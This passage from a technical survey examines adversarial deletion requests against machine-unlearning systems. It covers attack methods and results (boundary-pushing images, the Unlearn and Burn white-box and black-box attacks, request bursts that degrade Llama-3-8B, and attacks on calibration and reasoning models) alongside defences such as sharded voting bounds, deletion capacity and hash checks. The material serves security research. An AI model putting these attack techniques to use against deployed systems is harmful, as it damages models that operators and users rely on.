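The longer fine-tuning also uses much of the computation that unlearning was supposed to save. It ran for five epochs on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and two on AFHQ, while full retraining ran for ten, five and three and did almost no damage. A single epoch of fine-tuning was enough after the removal of one class's images, but it reached only 74.73% after the influence update on the worst logits.

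Each healed request uses up a spare, so an adversary who can make many requests can exhaust the supply, and one who can choose from a wide pool can pick unusual records for which no spare is close enough. Healing also restores some of what the deletion removed. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a scenario in which the unlearning is only apparent and serves to meet formal requirements. They say that healing protects especially well with exact unlearning, but all the healing results they report start from Fisher or influence updates.

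### A bound that holds whatever the adversary knows

Sharding allows a guarantee that depends only on the number of removals. In a system like SISA, each deletion changes one model, which has one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After $r$ deletions, the margin is therefore at least the original margin minus $2r$, so flipping a prediction takes at least about half as many deletions as there are votes in the original margin.

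Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove the exact version, for added records as well as removed ones. Let $v_a$ be the number of votes for the winning class $a$ and $v_b$ the number for another class $b$, and let $t_b$ be 1 if a tie between the two goes to $b$ and 0 if it goes to $a$. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of records added or removed is at most

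$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_a - \max_{b \neq a}(v_b + t_b)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and six spread over other classes. The margin is 16, so eight deletions can at worst produce a tie at 22 votes each. If ties go to "cat", $\rho = 8$ and an adversary needs at least nine deletions. If ties go to "dog", $\rho = 7$ and eight might be enough.

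The bound holds even if the adversary knows every weight and every training record. It is a minimum, and a real attack would usually need far more deletions, because nine are enough only if each removes a record from a different shard whose model votes "cat" and changes that vote to "dog". An adversary whose records all sit in five shards can change at most five votes, so it cannot flip this prediction however many records it deletes.

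Ordinary requests count towards the same total. If four ordinary deletions have already moved four votes from "cat" to "dog", the adversary needs only five more. The operator can recount the votes after each batch of requests, so it at least knows the current margin.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The shard a record goes to must depend only on the record. Levine and Feizi use a hash of its contents. If the operator dealt records out in order and dealt them again after each deletion, one removal could change many shards.
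- No model may learn from another model's shard, including through shared pretraining on records that somebody could ask to delete.
- Every model has exactly one vote for one class. A system that averages the models' confidence needs a different calculation.
- Training must be deterministic, because Levine and Feizi compare two systems trained from scratch. They sort each shard and fix the random seed. This matters less for deletion from a running SISA system, where the operator leaves the other models untouched.

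The retraining within a shard doesn't have to be good, because a model ruined by an approximate update still has only one vote, provided the update doesn't affect other shards.

Sharding lowers accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's system classified 70.16% of test images correctly. For at least half of the test images, the classification was both correct and guaranteed not to change under nine insertions or deletions, so an adversary with nine deletions cannot push overall accuracy below 50%. More shards raise the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of shards, but they can lower the typical one. With 250 shards, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the median guarantee fell to five. On MNIST, a much easier dataset, 1,200 shards gave 95.85% accuracy and a median guarantee of 448 changes to a training set of 60,000 images.

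The SISA system that Jasiorski and colleagues tested had three shards. Even when all three vote the same way, the bound guarantees the prediction against only one deletion, so it offers that system almost no protection. Two deletions would not necessarily flip the system's predictions, however.

It may be hard to do much better than voting schemes of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that their robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's central conjecture is true and the models within them learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

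Without sharding, some predictions depend on very few records. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a method that searches for a small set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. The method found such a set for about 80% of test items in a movie-review dataset, but only about 10% in a dataset of essays. For many items the set contained tens of examples, and in one case a single example was enough. The model had been quite confident in some of these predictions.

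The same can happen to a whole group of images. For each test image, *Datamodels* (2022) fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output based on which training images are present. The formulas identify the training images that matter most to a group of visually similar test images, and retraining without those training images significantly lowered accuracy on the group. An adversary with a narrow goal can therefore do harm with a number of removals that would barely change overall accuracy, even when unlearning is perfect.

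### Deletion capacity

The vote bound concerns one prediction at a time. For the average loss on new data, the corresponding idea is deletion capacity, which Sekhari and colleagues introduced. Write $F(w)$ for the expected loss of a model with weights $w$ on fresh data, $F^*$ for the lowest value that any weights can reach, and $w_U$ for the weights after the operator unlearns a set of records $U$. The deletion capacity is

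$$\max\Big\{ m : \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{U \subseteq D,\ |U| \le m} F(w_U)\Big] - F^* \le 0.01 \Big\}.$$

The inner maximum makes this a worst case, in which the adversary has seen the whole training set, can request the removal of any record in it, and chooses all $m$ removals. An operator who stays within capacity therefore does not need to know which requests are hostile, since any mixture of $k$ hostile and $m-k$ ordinary requests is no worse than $m$ hostile ones. The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary.

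The averaging example shows how much it matters whether the adversary chooses the removals. If the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a record, the excess loss is the squared error of the estimate, so a limit of 0.01 means the estimate must stay within 0.1 of the true value of 0.5. An adversary who deletes only 1s from the 1,000 records exceeds that limit at the 167th deletion. With random deletions, the expected excess loss stays below 0.01 until only 24 records remain, which takes 976 deletions, nearly six times as many.

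Sekhari and colleagues prove that no unlearning method can avoid this limit entirely. For some problems, the capacity is at most $cn$, for a constant $c$ below 1, even if the operator keeps all the remaining data. How close a method comes to the limit depends on how it uses the deletion request. An operator who trains with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the model hardly depends on any small group of records, can ignore deletion requests. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the capacity of this approach is $n/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Sekhari and colleagues reach $n/d^{1/4}$ with an algorithm that uses the records to be deleted. For a million records and 10,000 parameters, these formulas give 10,000 and 100,000 deletions respectively.

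Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, settled what is possible when the operator stores nothing about the training set except the model. For convex losses, those shaped like a bowl without separate dips, the capacity is proportional to

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the excess loss that the operator tolerates, $\varepsilon$ limits the departure from retraining, as in Guo and colleagues' definition, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. They also show that the guarantee weakens if the same deletions are spread over several requests. For a method that leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete, $k$ successive requests raise $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$ in the worst case. Twenty requests at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give $\varepsilon = 2$, which allows some outcomes to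 be more than seven times as likely as they would be after retraining.

The most precise result on retraining is recent. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, show that after $m$ adversarial deletions the excess loss of a retrained model is, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(\frac{m}{n}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary sampling error from a finite sample, and the second is the error the adversary adds. They are equal at $m = \sqrt{n}$. With a million records, an adversary with fewer than about 1,000 deletions adds less error than sampling already did, but one with 10,000 multiplies the error by about 100.

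Regehr and colleagues prove that even a better method than retraining can shrink the second term by at most a factor of $e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}$. A noticeable gain would require $\varepsilon$ to be about as large as the number of parameters, which makes the guarantee worthless except in very small models. The proof uses an adversary who deletes every record that carries information about the answer. Datasets that were originally quite different then become identical, and an algorithm that must behave as if it had been trained only on the remaining data cannot distinguish between them.

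Approximate methods add their own error to this. According to Regehr and colleagues' sharpened analysis, the error added by the Newton-step method that Sekhari and colleagues use, which resembles an influence update, grows with the fourth power of $m/n$, so it is negligible for small budgets but rises quickly as they grow.

That analysis covers deletions in one batch. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies deletions that arrive one by one, in models such as logistic regression with about as many parameters as records. It finds that one Newton step per deletion keeps errors from building up, even when a fixed fraction of the dataset is eventually deleted. If the operator may keep only the published model, it needs two steps, because the noise added before publication enters the next update. These results are much more reassuring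 than the worst-case total of Guo and colleagues, which grows with every removal. However, Shang and colleagues fix the order of deletions in advance, so their analysis describes a stream of ordinary requests better than one arranged by an adversary.

Capacity also depends on how the training is organised. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) extends the definition to training spread over many computers without a central server. In that setting, the capacity of the approach based on differential privacy depends on the number of computers rather than the total number of records.

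None of these formulas applies to deep networks, whose losses are not convex. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that most unlearning theory covers convex losses and models with few parameters, and that the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown.

### Bursts of requests against language models

For language models, the number of separate requests can matter more than the amount of data. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who poses as a normal user and sends many deletion requests in quick succession, so that the repeated updates ruin the model. The paper compares this to a denial-of-service attack. The adversary doesn't need access to the weights, but the operator must accept the requests and process them one at a time.

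In experiments with gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, removing the data in a single step had little effect, but removing it sequentially caused a rapid decline after only 25 requests. A further experiment compared several methods over 300 requests, using 600 invented texts that imitate personal information, copyrighted work and harmful content. The measure of damage was retain utility, which is 1 if the model handles the retained texts as well as a reference model that never saw the deleted ones, and 0 if it has lost the retained texts completely.

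| Unlearning method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| NPO with a penalty for drift on the retain set | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

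NPO, or negative preference optimization, is a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and FIT is Xu and colleagues' own method. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's performance beyond the texts in the experiment. After 300 requests, Llama-3-8B scored 24.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, which is about what random guessing would score. It solved none of the school mathematics problems in another test, where the reference model solved 58.8%.

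In the second row of the table, the method had ruined Llama-3-8B after 60 requests, yet the model had recovered about half of its utility after 300. Each update includes some ordinary training on the retained texts, which may have repaired earlier damage. If so, later requests stabilised the model, as Jasiorski and colleagues suspected could happen, although Xu and colleagues didn't set out to test that.

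Part of the trouble comes from requests that resemble each other. Each update further lowers the probability of the words they share, until the model can hardly use them. FIT therefore discards passages that are very similar to earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. This exception is meant to ensure that sensitive details, such as a different name in an otherwise identical sentence, are still unlearned. FIT also chooses a gentler or harsher update for each request and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request.

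The filter contributes the least of the three defences. After 300 requests on Llama-3-8B, retain utility was 0.71 with all three, 0.63 without the filter, 0.48 without the choice of layers, and 0.07 without the choice of update. An adversary who varied the wording and subject of its requests could probably get past the filter, but would still face the other two defences.

Xu and colleagues split their texts into forget and retain sets at random, so these results measure the effect of many requests that no adversary chose. An adversary who picked the texts might need fewer than 25. An operator might avoid much of the damage by collecting the requests and processing them together, since the single-step removal did so little damage. People who asked for deletion would then have to wait longer.

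## Knowledge of the system: no access, query access and access to the weights

An adversary who can request only a few deletions has to predict how each one will change the model. Jasiorski and colleagues define levels of access that differ in how well the adversary can make that prediction.

| Access | What the adversary sees | What it can calculate | What it must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (system-agnostic) | Only what is generally known about the task | The behaviour of a model that it trains itself | How the real model treats any given record |
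| Queries (output-aware) | Labels or probabilities for inputs of its choice | The loss on each record it holds, and how the answers change when an input changes | The direction in which a deletion will move the weights |
| Weights (parameter-aware) | Every parameter | The gradient of any record, and the result of an update if it knows the unlearning method | The retained data, other people's requests and any randomness in the update |

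### Attacking without seeing the model

A system-agnostic adversary may know that a model recognises animals, and it can request the removal of records chosen at random or all from one class. The burst of requests that Xu and colleagues describe needs no more knowledge than this, because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. But the adversary can't check whether an attack worked, and it may waste requests on records that hardly affect the model.

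In the setting that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, a company trains an image classifier and hands it to a cloud provider, which answers queries and carries out deletions. The provider keeps no copy of the training data, so people who want an image removed have to upload it, which lets them alter it first. If the altered images damage the classifier more than the originals would have, Hu and colleagues call the result over-unlearning. For example, a classifier might recognise 90% of dogs, and 88% after an honest deletion of some dog pictures. If altered versions of those pictures lower the figure to 80%, the provider has over-unlearned.

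The simplest attack by Hu and colleagues, blending, makes almost no use of the model. The requester mixes a picture of a cat into each aeroplane picture, hoping that unlearning the mixtures will make the model worse at recognising cats. Hu and colleagues also relabel each mixture with the model's prediction, which takes one query per image. On CIFAR-10, 400 aeroplanes with 30% cat mixed in lowered accuracy on cats by 0.7 percentage points more than an honest deletion did. With 2,000 aeroplanes and 50% cat, the extra loss was 8.1 points. Mixing 30% of a bird, horse or ship into 2,000 aeroplanes lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points, and blending had no measurable effect on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. General knowledge of the task was of little use here, even to a requester who could alter half the training images of a class.

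### What queries add

If a service returns a probability for each class, the adversary can calculate the loss on any record it holds as $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. One query per record is enough to rank the records by loss, which is essentially what the worst-logits attack of Jasiorski and colleagues requires. The adversary can also use the probabilities to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, but not to find how the logits depend on the weights. It therefore has some idea of how much a deletion will change the model, but not of the direction of the change.

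Queries also show how the answers change when the input changes. Let $f(x)$ be a score, computed from the model's probabilities, that measures how close the model is to changing its answer for an image $x$. An adversary can estimate the slope for one pixel value $j$ by changing it slightly:

$$g_j \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_j) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_j$ is a vector that is 1 at position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 such values, so a complete gradient for a single image takes 3,073 queries. The method that Hu and colleagues use adjusts individual values instead of waiting for the whole gradient.

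The requester uses these slopes to move each image towards the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The Pushing-I version stops just before the boundary, and Pushing-II stops just after it. Hu and colleagues reason that such images carry more information because they are ambiguous to the model. A more concrete explanation is that, as with the worst logits, images classified with less confidence have larger gradients and can move the weights further.

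The provider in these experiments used a gradient-based update that overwrites the uploaded images with random noise. The table gives the model's accuracy on all test images after this update.

| Dataset | Images deleted | Honest request | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
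| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10 | 200 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

Overall accuracy hides much of the harm. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 81.7% of aeroplanes correctly after an honest deletion of 400 aeroplanes, but only about 29.5% after the pushed versions. Aeroplanes are a tenth of the test set, so this accounts for about five of the six points lost overall. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most one point. When Hu and colleagues pushed 200 apple pictures towards "sweet pepper", the model classified two to five of the 100 test apples correctly, compared with 54 after an honest deletion, and classified more than 40 as sweet peppers. The requester can therefore partly choose which mistake the model will make.

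The size of the effect varied with the model. With 400 aeroplanes, a ResNet lost 2.5 points to Pushing-I and 1.1 to Pushing-II, while the VGG network in the table lost more than five.

This requester has ordinary query access and plans the whole attack using the model as it stands before the deletion. Because it never observes the effect of unlearning an image, it relies on the rule of thumb that images near the boundary matter most.

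### What the weights add

An adversary who can read the weights and knows the unlearning method doesn't need a rule of thumb. Take a single step of gradient ascent on a record $x$, with $\ell$ for the loss on one record and $L_r$ for the average loss on the retained data. The new weights are $w' = w + \eta\,\nabla_w \ell(x; w)$, and for a small step the retained loss becomes approximately

$$L_r(w') \approx L_r(w) + \eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_r(w),\; \nabla_w \ell(x; w)\big\rangle.$$

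Deleting a record does the most harm if its gradient is long and points in the direction that raises the loss on everything else. With the weights and a sample of similar data, the adversary can calculate how far the gradient extends in that direction for every record it might ask to delete. The adversary doesn't need to see the weights after unlearning, because it can calculate them itself.

An adversary that can also alter the record can calculate how changing each pixel would change the record's gradient, and how that would change the new weights and so the retained loss. This is called differentiating through the update, and standard machine-learning software can do it automatically. The white-box attack in *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. The adversary starts from an ordinary set of images and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that unlearning the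 set would do more damage.

Huang and colleagues analyze how much damage altered records can do to a simple linear classifier. Its weights are $h = \sum_i y_i x_i$, where each record $x_i$ has a length of about 1 and a label $y_i$ of $1$ or $-1$. To unlearn a record, the operator subtracts $y_i x_i$, which for honest requests leaves exactly the sum that retraining would produce. But they prove that when the number of dimensions far exceeds the number of training records $n$, moving each forgotten record by a distance $\varepsilon$ can make the classifier wrong about every retained record. The number of altered records required is proportional to $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$.

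One way to see this is to let the adversary shift each of its $m$ records by $\varepsilon$ so that every subtraction also takes away a little of the retained data's sum. A retained record starts with a margin of about 1 and ends with about

$$1 - \frac{m\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_r}},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of retained records. If $n_r = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the margin turns negative once $m$ exceeds 20. To find the direction of the shift, the adversary only has to subtract its own records from the weights, so it doesn't need to know anyone else's data. The proof that unlearning is exact still holds, but only for requests that name records in $D$.

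### The white-box and black-box attacks in *Unlearn and Burn*

Huang and colleagues tested their attacks on a ResNet-18 from a 2023 unlearning competition, trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet. The operator unlearned between 10 and 100 images with gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants. One variant adds ordinary descent on the retained data, and the other penalises changes in the model's predictions on that data. Plain ascent took a single step, since 100 images fit in one batch. Honest requests did little harm on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy on retained images stayed at 98% or higher and test accuracy stayed at 87% to 88%.

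The white-box adversary has the model's weights. The black-box adversary doesn't know the weights or the architecture but can observe the model's loss on examples it chooses. Both know the unlearning method and hold some of the training data. In the published version, the white-box attack reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, and the black-box attack reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%. The 3.6% result is well below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, and the other three are close to chance.

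These figures are for the most successful attacks. The table below shows how the number of images affects the largest drop in accuracy on retained data, in percentage points. The white-box columns are for the variant with descent on the retained data, which should be harder to attack than plain ascent. The "substitute" column is for an attack planned on a different model without querying the target.

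| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, substitute | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.9 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 80.3 |
| 20 | 93.6 | 37.4 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| 50 | 93.5 | 14.2 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 89.3 | 3.9 | 96.7 | 56.0 |

The white-box attack works about equally well at every size, and the gentler update doesn't stop it. With plain ascent and 20 images, the largest drop on CIFAR-10 was 95.1 points. The attack can also concentrate on one class, causing a large drop there while the others fall by less than 10 points.

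The black-box attack on ImageNet is far less reliable than its best results suggest. Huang and colleagues ran each condition on five random starting sets. For 50 images, accuracy dropped by a mean of 55.8 points with a standard deviation of 45.6, which is consistent with three sets ruining the model's accuracy and two having no effect. For 100 images, the mean drop was 26.4 points.

The 2024 preprint gives inconsistent results for the black-box attack on CIFAR-10. Its text reports that accuracy on retained images drops by up to 89.6%, but the largest drop in its table is 42.1 points, for ten images, and the drop shrinks to 15.3 points for 100 images. The published test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack is consistent with the text. Test accuracy is about 87% after an honest request, so the table's largest test-set drop, 38 points, would have left it at about 49%. The 89.6% figure is therefore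 the one to use, and the effect of the number of images on this attack is uncertain.

Every result is also the best that Huang and colleagues found over a grid of attack settings. An adversary with the weights can search the same grid in private with little computation. One white-box run took about 72 seconds of GPU time on CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 29 minutes on ImageNet. An adversary without the weights would have to find good settings some other way.

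### How much the black-box attacker can see

Taken at face value, the published figures suggest that the weights are worth little, because the black-box attack does almost as well. But this adversary sees much more than a user of an ordinary service. To estimate how the pixels should change, it draws a small random alteration $\Delta$ of the whole forget set $X$ and compares two outcomes:

$$\nabla g(X) \approx \frac{g(X + \Delta) - g(X - \Delta)}{2}\,\Delta.$$

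Here $g(X)$ is the loss on the retained data after the operator unlearns $X$. Each estimate therefore requires two trial deletions, both starting from the original model, and a report of the loss after each.

On ImageNet, the version that Huang and colleagues timed takes 1,000 steps and averages five estimates per step, which requires at least 10,000 trial deletions. With ten images in each trial, the adversary would make 100,000 deletion requests to prepare a final request for ten. The operator would also have to restore the model after every trial, but in a real service each deletion would permanently change the model, and the operator would probably notice the damage long before the adversary had finished. To run the trials privately, the adversary would need a copy of the model, and therefore the weights.

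Huang and colleagues' black-box adversary has considerably more access than an output-aware one, though it still lacks the parameters. Comparing their two attacks mostly shows how much weaker the attack becomes when the adversary estimates the gradient instead of calculating it.

Estimating the gradient should weaken the attack more as the request grows. A random direction in $N$ dimensions captures on average only $1/N$ of the gradient's squared length, and $N$ is 30,720 for ten CIFAR-10 images and 307,200 for a hundred. Huang and colleagues give a similar reason for the weaker results with larger sets. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since ImageNet images have many more pixels and the attack still ruined the ImageNet model in some runs.

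The substitute column better shows what an adversary can do without trial deletions. Huang and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, planned the white-box attack on it and submitted the resulting images to the target. Accuracy on the retained data fell by an average of 48.4 points with ten images, but by only 3.6 with 100. Access to the real model's weights therefore helps an adversary far more than the headline comparison suggests, at least for larger requests. It also helps with ten images, where the largest drop was 68.0 points with the substitute and 91.9 with the weights.

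The substitute favoured the adversary because it had the same architecture and training set as the target. The adversary never contacts the target, so it counts as system-agnostic, but it knows the training set and used it to build a good imitation of the target. A system-agnostic adversary is therefore harmless only if it also lacks the means to train a similar system.

Knowledge of the unlearning method mattered less in the narrow range of methods that Huang and colleagues tested. They planned attacks for one of the three methods and ran them against each of the others. With 20 images, the largest drop was always between 91.3 and 95.1 points. However, all three methods include the same ascent step on the forget set, so the adversary's guess was never far wrong. An attack planned for gradient ascent might do nothing to a deep network that the operator updates with Fisher noise, because the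 content of the removed images barely affects that update.

### Requests for data that the model never saw

The attacks of Huang and colleagues also depend on the operator accepting requests to delete altered training images, which are not themselves in the training set. Under full retraining, such a request would have no effect, because there would be nothing to leave out. Gradient ascent, however, will unlearn any image the operator gives it.

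The adversary doesn't need to start from a training image. Huang and colleagues started the black-box attack from ten images of random pixels, and accuracy on the retained data fell by 67.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 30.7 points on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, the drops were 20.9 and 8.6 points, respectively. An adversary who never contributed to the training set can therefore attack such a system, provided they can observe the trial deletions.

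A check on incoming requests should catch random pixels easily. Altered training images are harder to catch, because honest people may also submit imperfect copies, such as a photograph that a phone or website has compressed. To imitate such copies, Huang and colleagues saved 100 training images as JPEG files at three quality levels and tested whether the operator could tell them from the adversary's images.

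They tried four kinds of image hash, a neural network's measure of visual similarity, and the plain distance between pixels. Each method measures how far a submitted image is from the original and rejects it if the distance exceeds a threshold. The hashes are approximate fingerprints that stay similar when an image changes slightly, unlike the exact hashes that most software uses to verify files. The standard measure of such a detector is the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image is further from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy is from its own. The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

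| Detection method | Unrestricted attack | Attack limited to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 0.84–0.96 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Perceptual hash | 0.94–0.99 | 0.13–0.43 |
| Difference hash | 0.92–0.99 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Wavelet hash | 0.80–0.93 | 0.18–0.37 |
| Neural similarity (LPIPS) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87–1.00 | 0.00 |

All six detection methods worked fairly well when the adversary could change the images freely, but every one did worse than guessing when Huang and colleagues limited the size of the changes. The last two scored zero, which means that essentially all the malicious images were closer to the originals than the compressed copies were. Any threshold that let honest people through would also let the adversary through. The limit weakened the attack only slightly, reducing the drop in accuracy on retained data from 92.8 to 84.1 points.

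The exact hash check that Jasiorski and colleagues suggest would stop these altered images, because changing a single pixel changes the hash. But it would also reject requests from honest people whose copies differ from the stored ones, and it doesn't help if the adversary planted the altered image before training, since the hash then matches. An operator who has kept the training data has a better option, which Huang and colleagues also propose. The operator can find the stored image closest to the submitted one and unlearn the stored version. The adversary can then influence which images the operator unlearns but not what they contain.

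The provider that Hu and colleagues describe has no stored images to search. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users name an entity instead of submitting data. The operator then works out what the model knows about that entity and how much to remove. Users therefore can't submit altered records, and the operator avoids the difficult task of vetting strangers' text. However, users still choose the entity, which is all that the proxy attack of Li and colleagues requires.

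### When only real training data counts

Huang and colleagues tested how much harm remains if the operator unlearns only genuine training images. They drew 3,000 random sets of each size from CIFAR-10, unlearned each set with gradient ascent and measured the error on the retained data.

| Images removed | Lowest error | Mean error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
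| 50 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

For ten images, an adversary who can predict the outcome and pick the worst set raises the error about 27 points above the mean, which is what an adversary with no information can expect. This is much less than the roughly 90 points possible with altered images, but it is still a serious loss from ten legitimate requests. The highest error comes from only 3,000 random draws out of an enormous number of possible sets, so a deliberate search with the weights would probably find a worse set.

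Larger sets did less harm, probably because the update averages the gradients across a batch, so unusual images have less influence in a larger one. Processing requests in batches, which also helps against bursts, would therefore reduce this risk for an operator who uses gradient ascent. When Huang and colleagues instead tested exact unlearning, by retraining after removing each of 500 random sets of each size, the potential harm increased slightly as the sets grew, because more data was missing.

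An adversary who sees only the model's outputs might find some of the harmful sets by ranking records by loss, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. A record's loss indicates only roughly how long its gradient is. If the gradients of ten badly classified images point in different directions, they may largely cancel out, and the adversary can't detect this without the weights.

### Attacks on robustness, confidence and reasoning

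Several attacks mostly preserve ordinary accuracy but damage something else. They show more clearly why an attacker would want the weights, because a narrow goal requires choosing removals more precisely. An early one targets models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that removing even random training images weakens this resistance. Their adversary can request the removal of only real training samples and, in the main version, knows the original model.

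The attack uses the model's internal representations to find training images close to a chosen victim image, giving priority to those in the direction an adversarial perturbation would move the victim. Removing them leaves few training images near the victim, so the model has less evidence about where the decision boundary should be. An adversary who saw only outputs could not measure these distances directly.

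Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, aim at the model's confidence. A medical classifier might still give the correct diagnosis but with so little confidence that a doctor ignores it, or give a wrong one with too much. Their white-box adversary has complete knowledge of the system and chooses which real training records to delete. In place of repeated trial deletions, it calculates the direction in which the weights would have to move to change confidence on the victim images. It then looks for a set of deletions $S$ whose update $\Delta w(S)$ points the same way:

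$$\max_{S}\; \frac{\langle v,\; \Delta w(S)\rangle}{\|v\|\,\|\Delta w(S)\|},$$

where $v$ is the desired direction. All of this uses the weights before unlearning.

The attack raised the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, across six ways of calculating confidence, the error was between 0.10 and 0.14 before the attack and between 0.21 and 0.34 afterwards. Deleting random records hardly changed it. An operator who monitored only the predicted labels could miss the attack, because it is designed to preserve them.

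In the black-box version, the adversary knows nothing about the target model and plans the deletions using substitute models. Qian and colleagues report that the attack also worked on other architectures and on five other unlearning methods, including SISA. SISA unlearns exactly, so the damage in that case must come from the loss of the deleted records. The adversary still needs real training records close to its victims.

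*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of alignment to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The adversary wants a wrong answer with reasoning that appears to support it, because a reader would notice if the reasoning led to a different answer. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is wrong and another language model judges the reasoning coherent.

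The white-box adversary knows the architecture and the training data. It either selects real training examples for deletion or appends a short optimised string of text to the examples it submits. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 20 movie reviews that the model had originally classified correctly, with deletions equal to 1% to 5% of the training set. Appending optimised text consistently worked better than selection alone. In one test at 5%, it succeeded three times as often as appending random text of the same length. As in the image experiments, the adversary gains a great deal from altering the examples it submits, but a strict check for membership in the training set would remove that advantage.

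They also reversed the goal, degrading the reasoning while keeping the answer correct. As the share of deleted data rose from 2% to 10%, the loss in reasoning quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, grew from 40% to 70% in one set of tests. The score for the final answers did not fall. Here too, an operator who tested only accuracy would not notice the damage.

In a test by Chen and colleagues, an adversary without access to the model or its training data prepares the attack on a substitute reasoning model and a dataset of Twitter messages, then uses it against a model trained on movie reviews. Transfer scores between two models of different sizes were 0.85 in one direction and 0.94 in the other. These scores are relative to the highest success rate in the experiment, so they show that the attack transfers well but don't measure how often it succeeds. The attack needs very little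 knowledge of the system, but it depends on an operator who will unlearn data the target never trained on, in this test the adversary's own Twitter messages.

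## Adversaries who see each updated model

An adversary can fix its list of deletions in advance or choose each one after seeing the current model. It can also examine a single model or compare the models before and after a deletion. These choices are independent, since an adversary with a fixed list can still compare all the resulting models, and one that adapts its requests may never look at earlier models.

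Deletion requests often depend on the published model even when nobody is attacking it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes people who ask for deletion because they dislike what a published model reveals about them. If security researchers show that a model exposes certain people in its training data, many of those people may request deletion at once.

### The game between requester and operator

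Gupta and colleagues model this as a game. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Q$ for the requester.

1. The operator trains a model $\theta_0 = A(D_0)$ and publishes some output $\psi_0$, which may be the weights or only predicted labels.
2. At step $t$, the requester chooses a record to delete or add, using everything published so far: $u_t = Q(\psi_0, u_1, \psi_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, \psi_{t-1})$.
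3. The operator computes $\theta_t = U(D_{t-1}, u_t, s_{t-1})$, where $s_{t-1}$ is stored information such as the contents of the shards. It publishes $\psi_t$ and updates the dataset to $D_t$.

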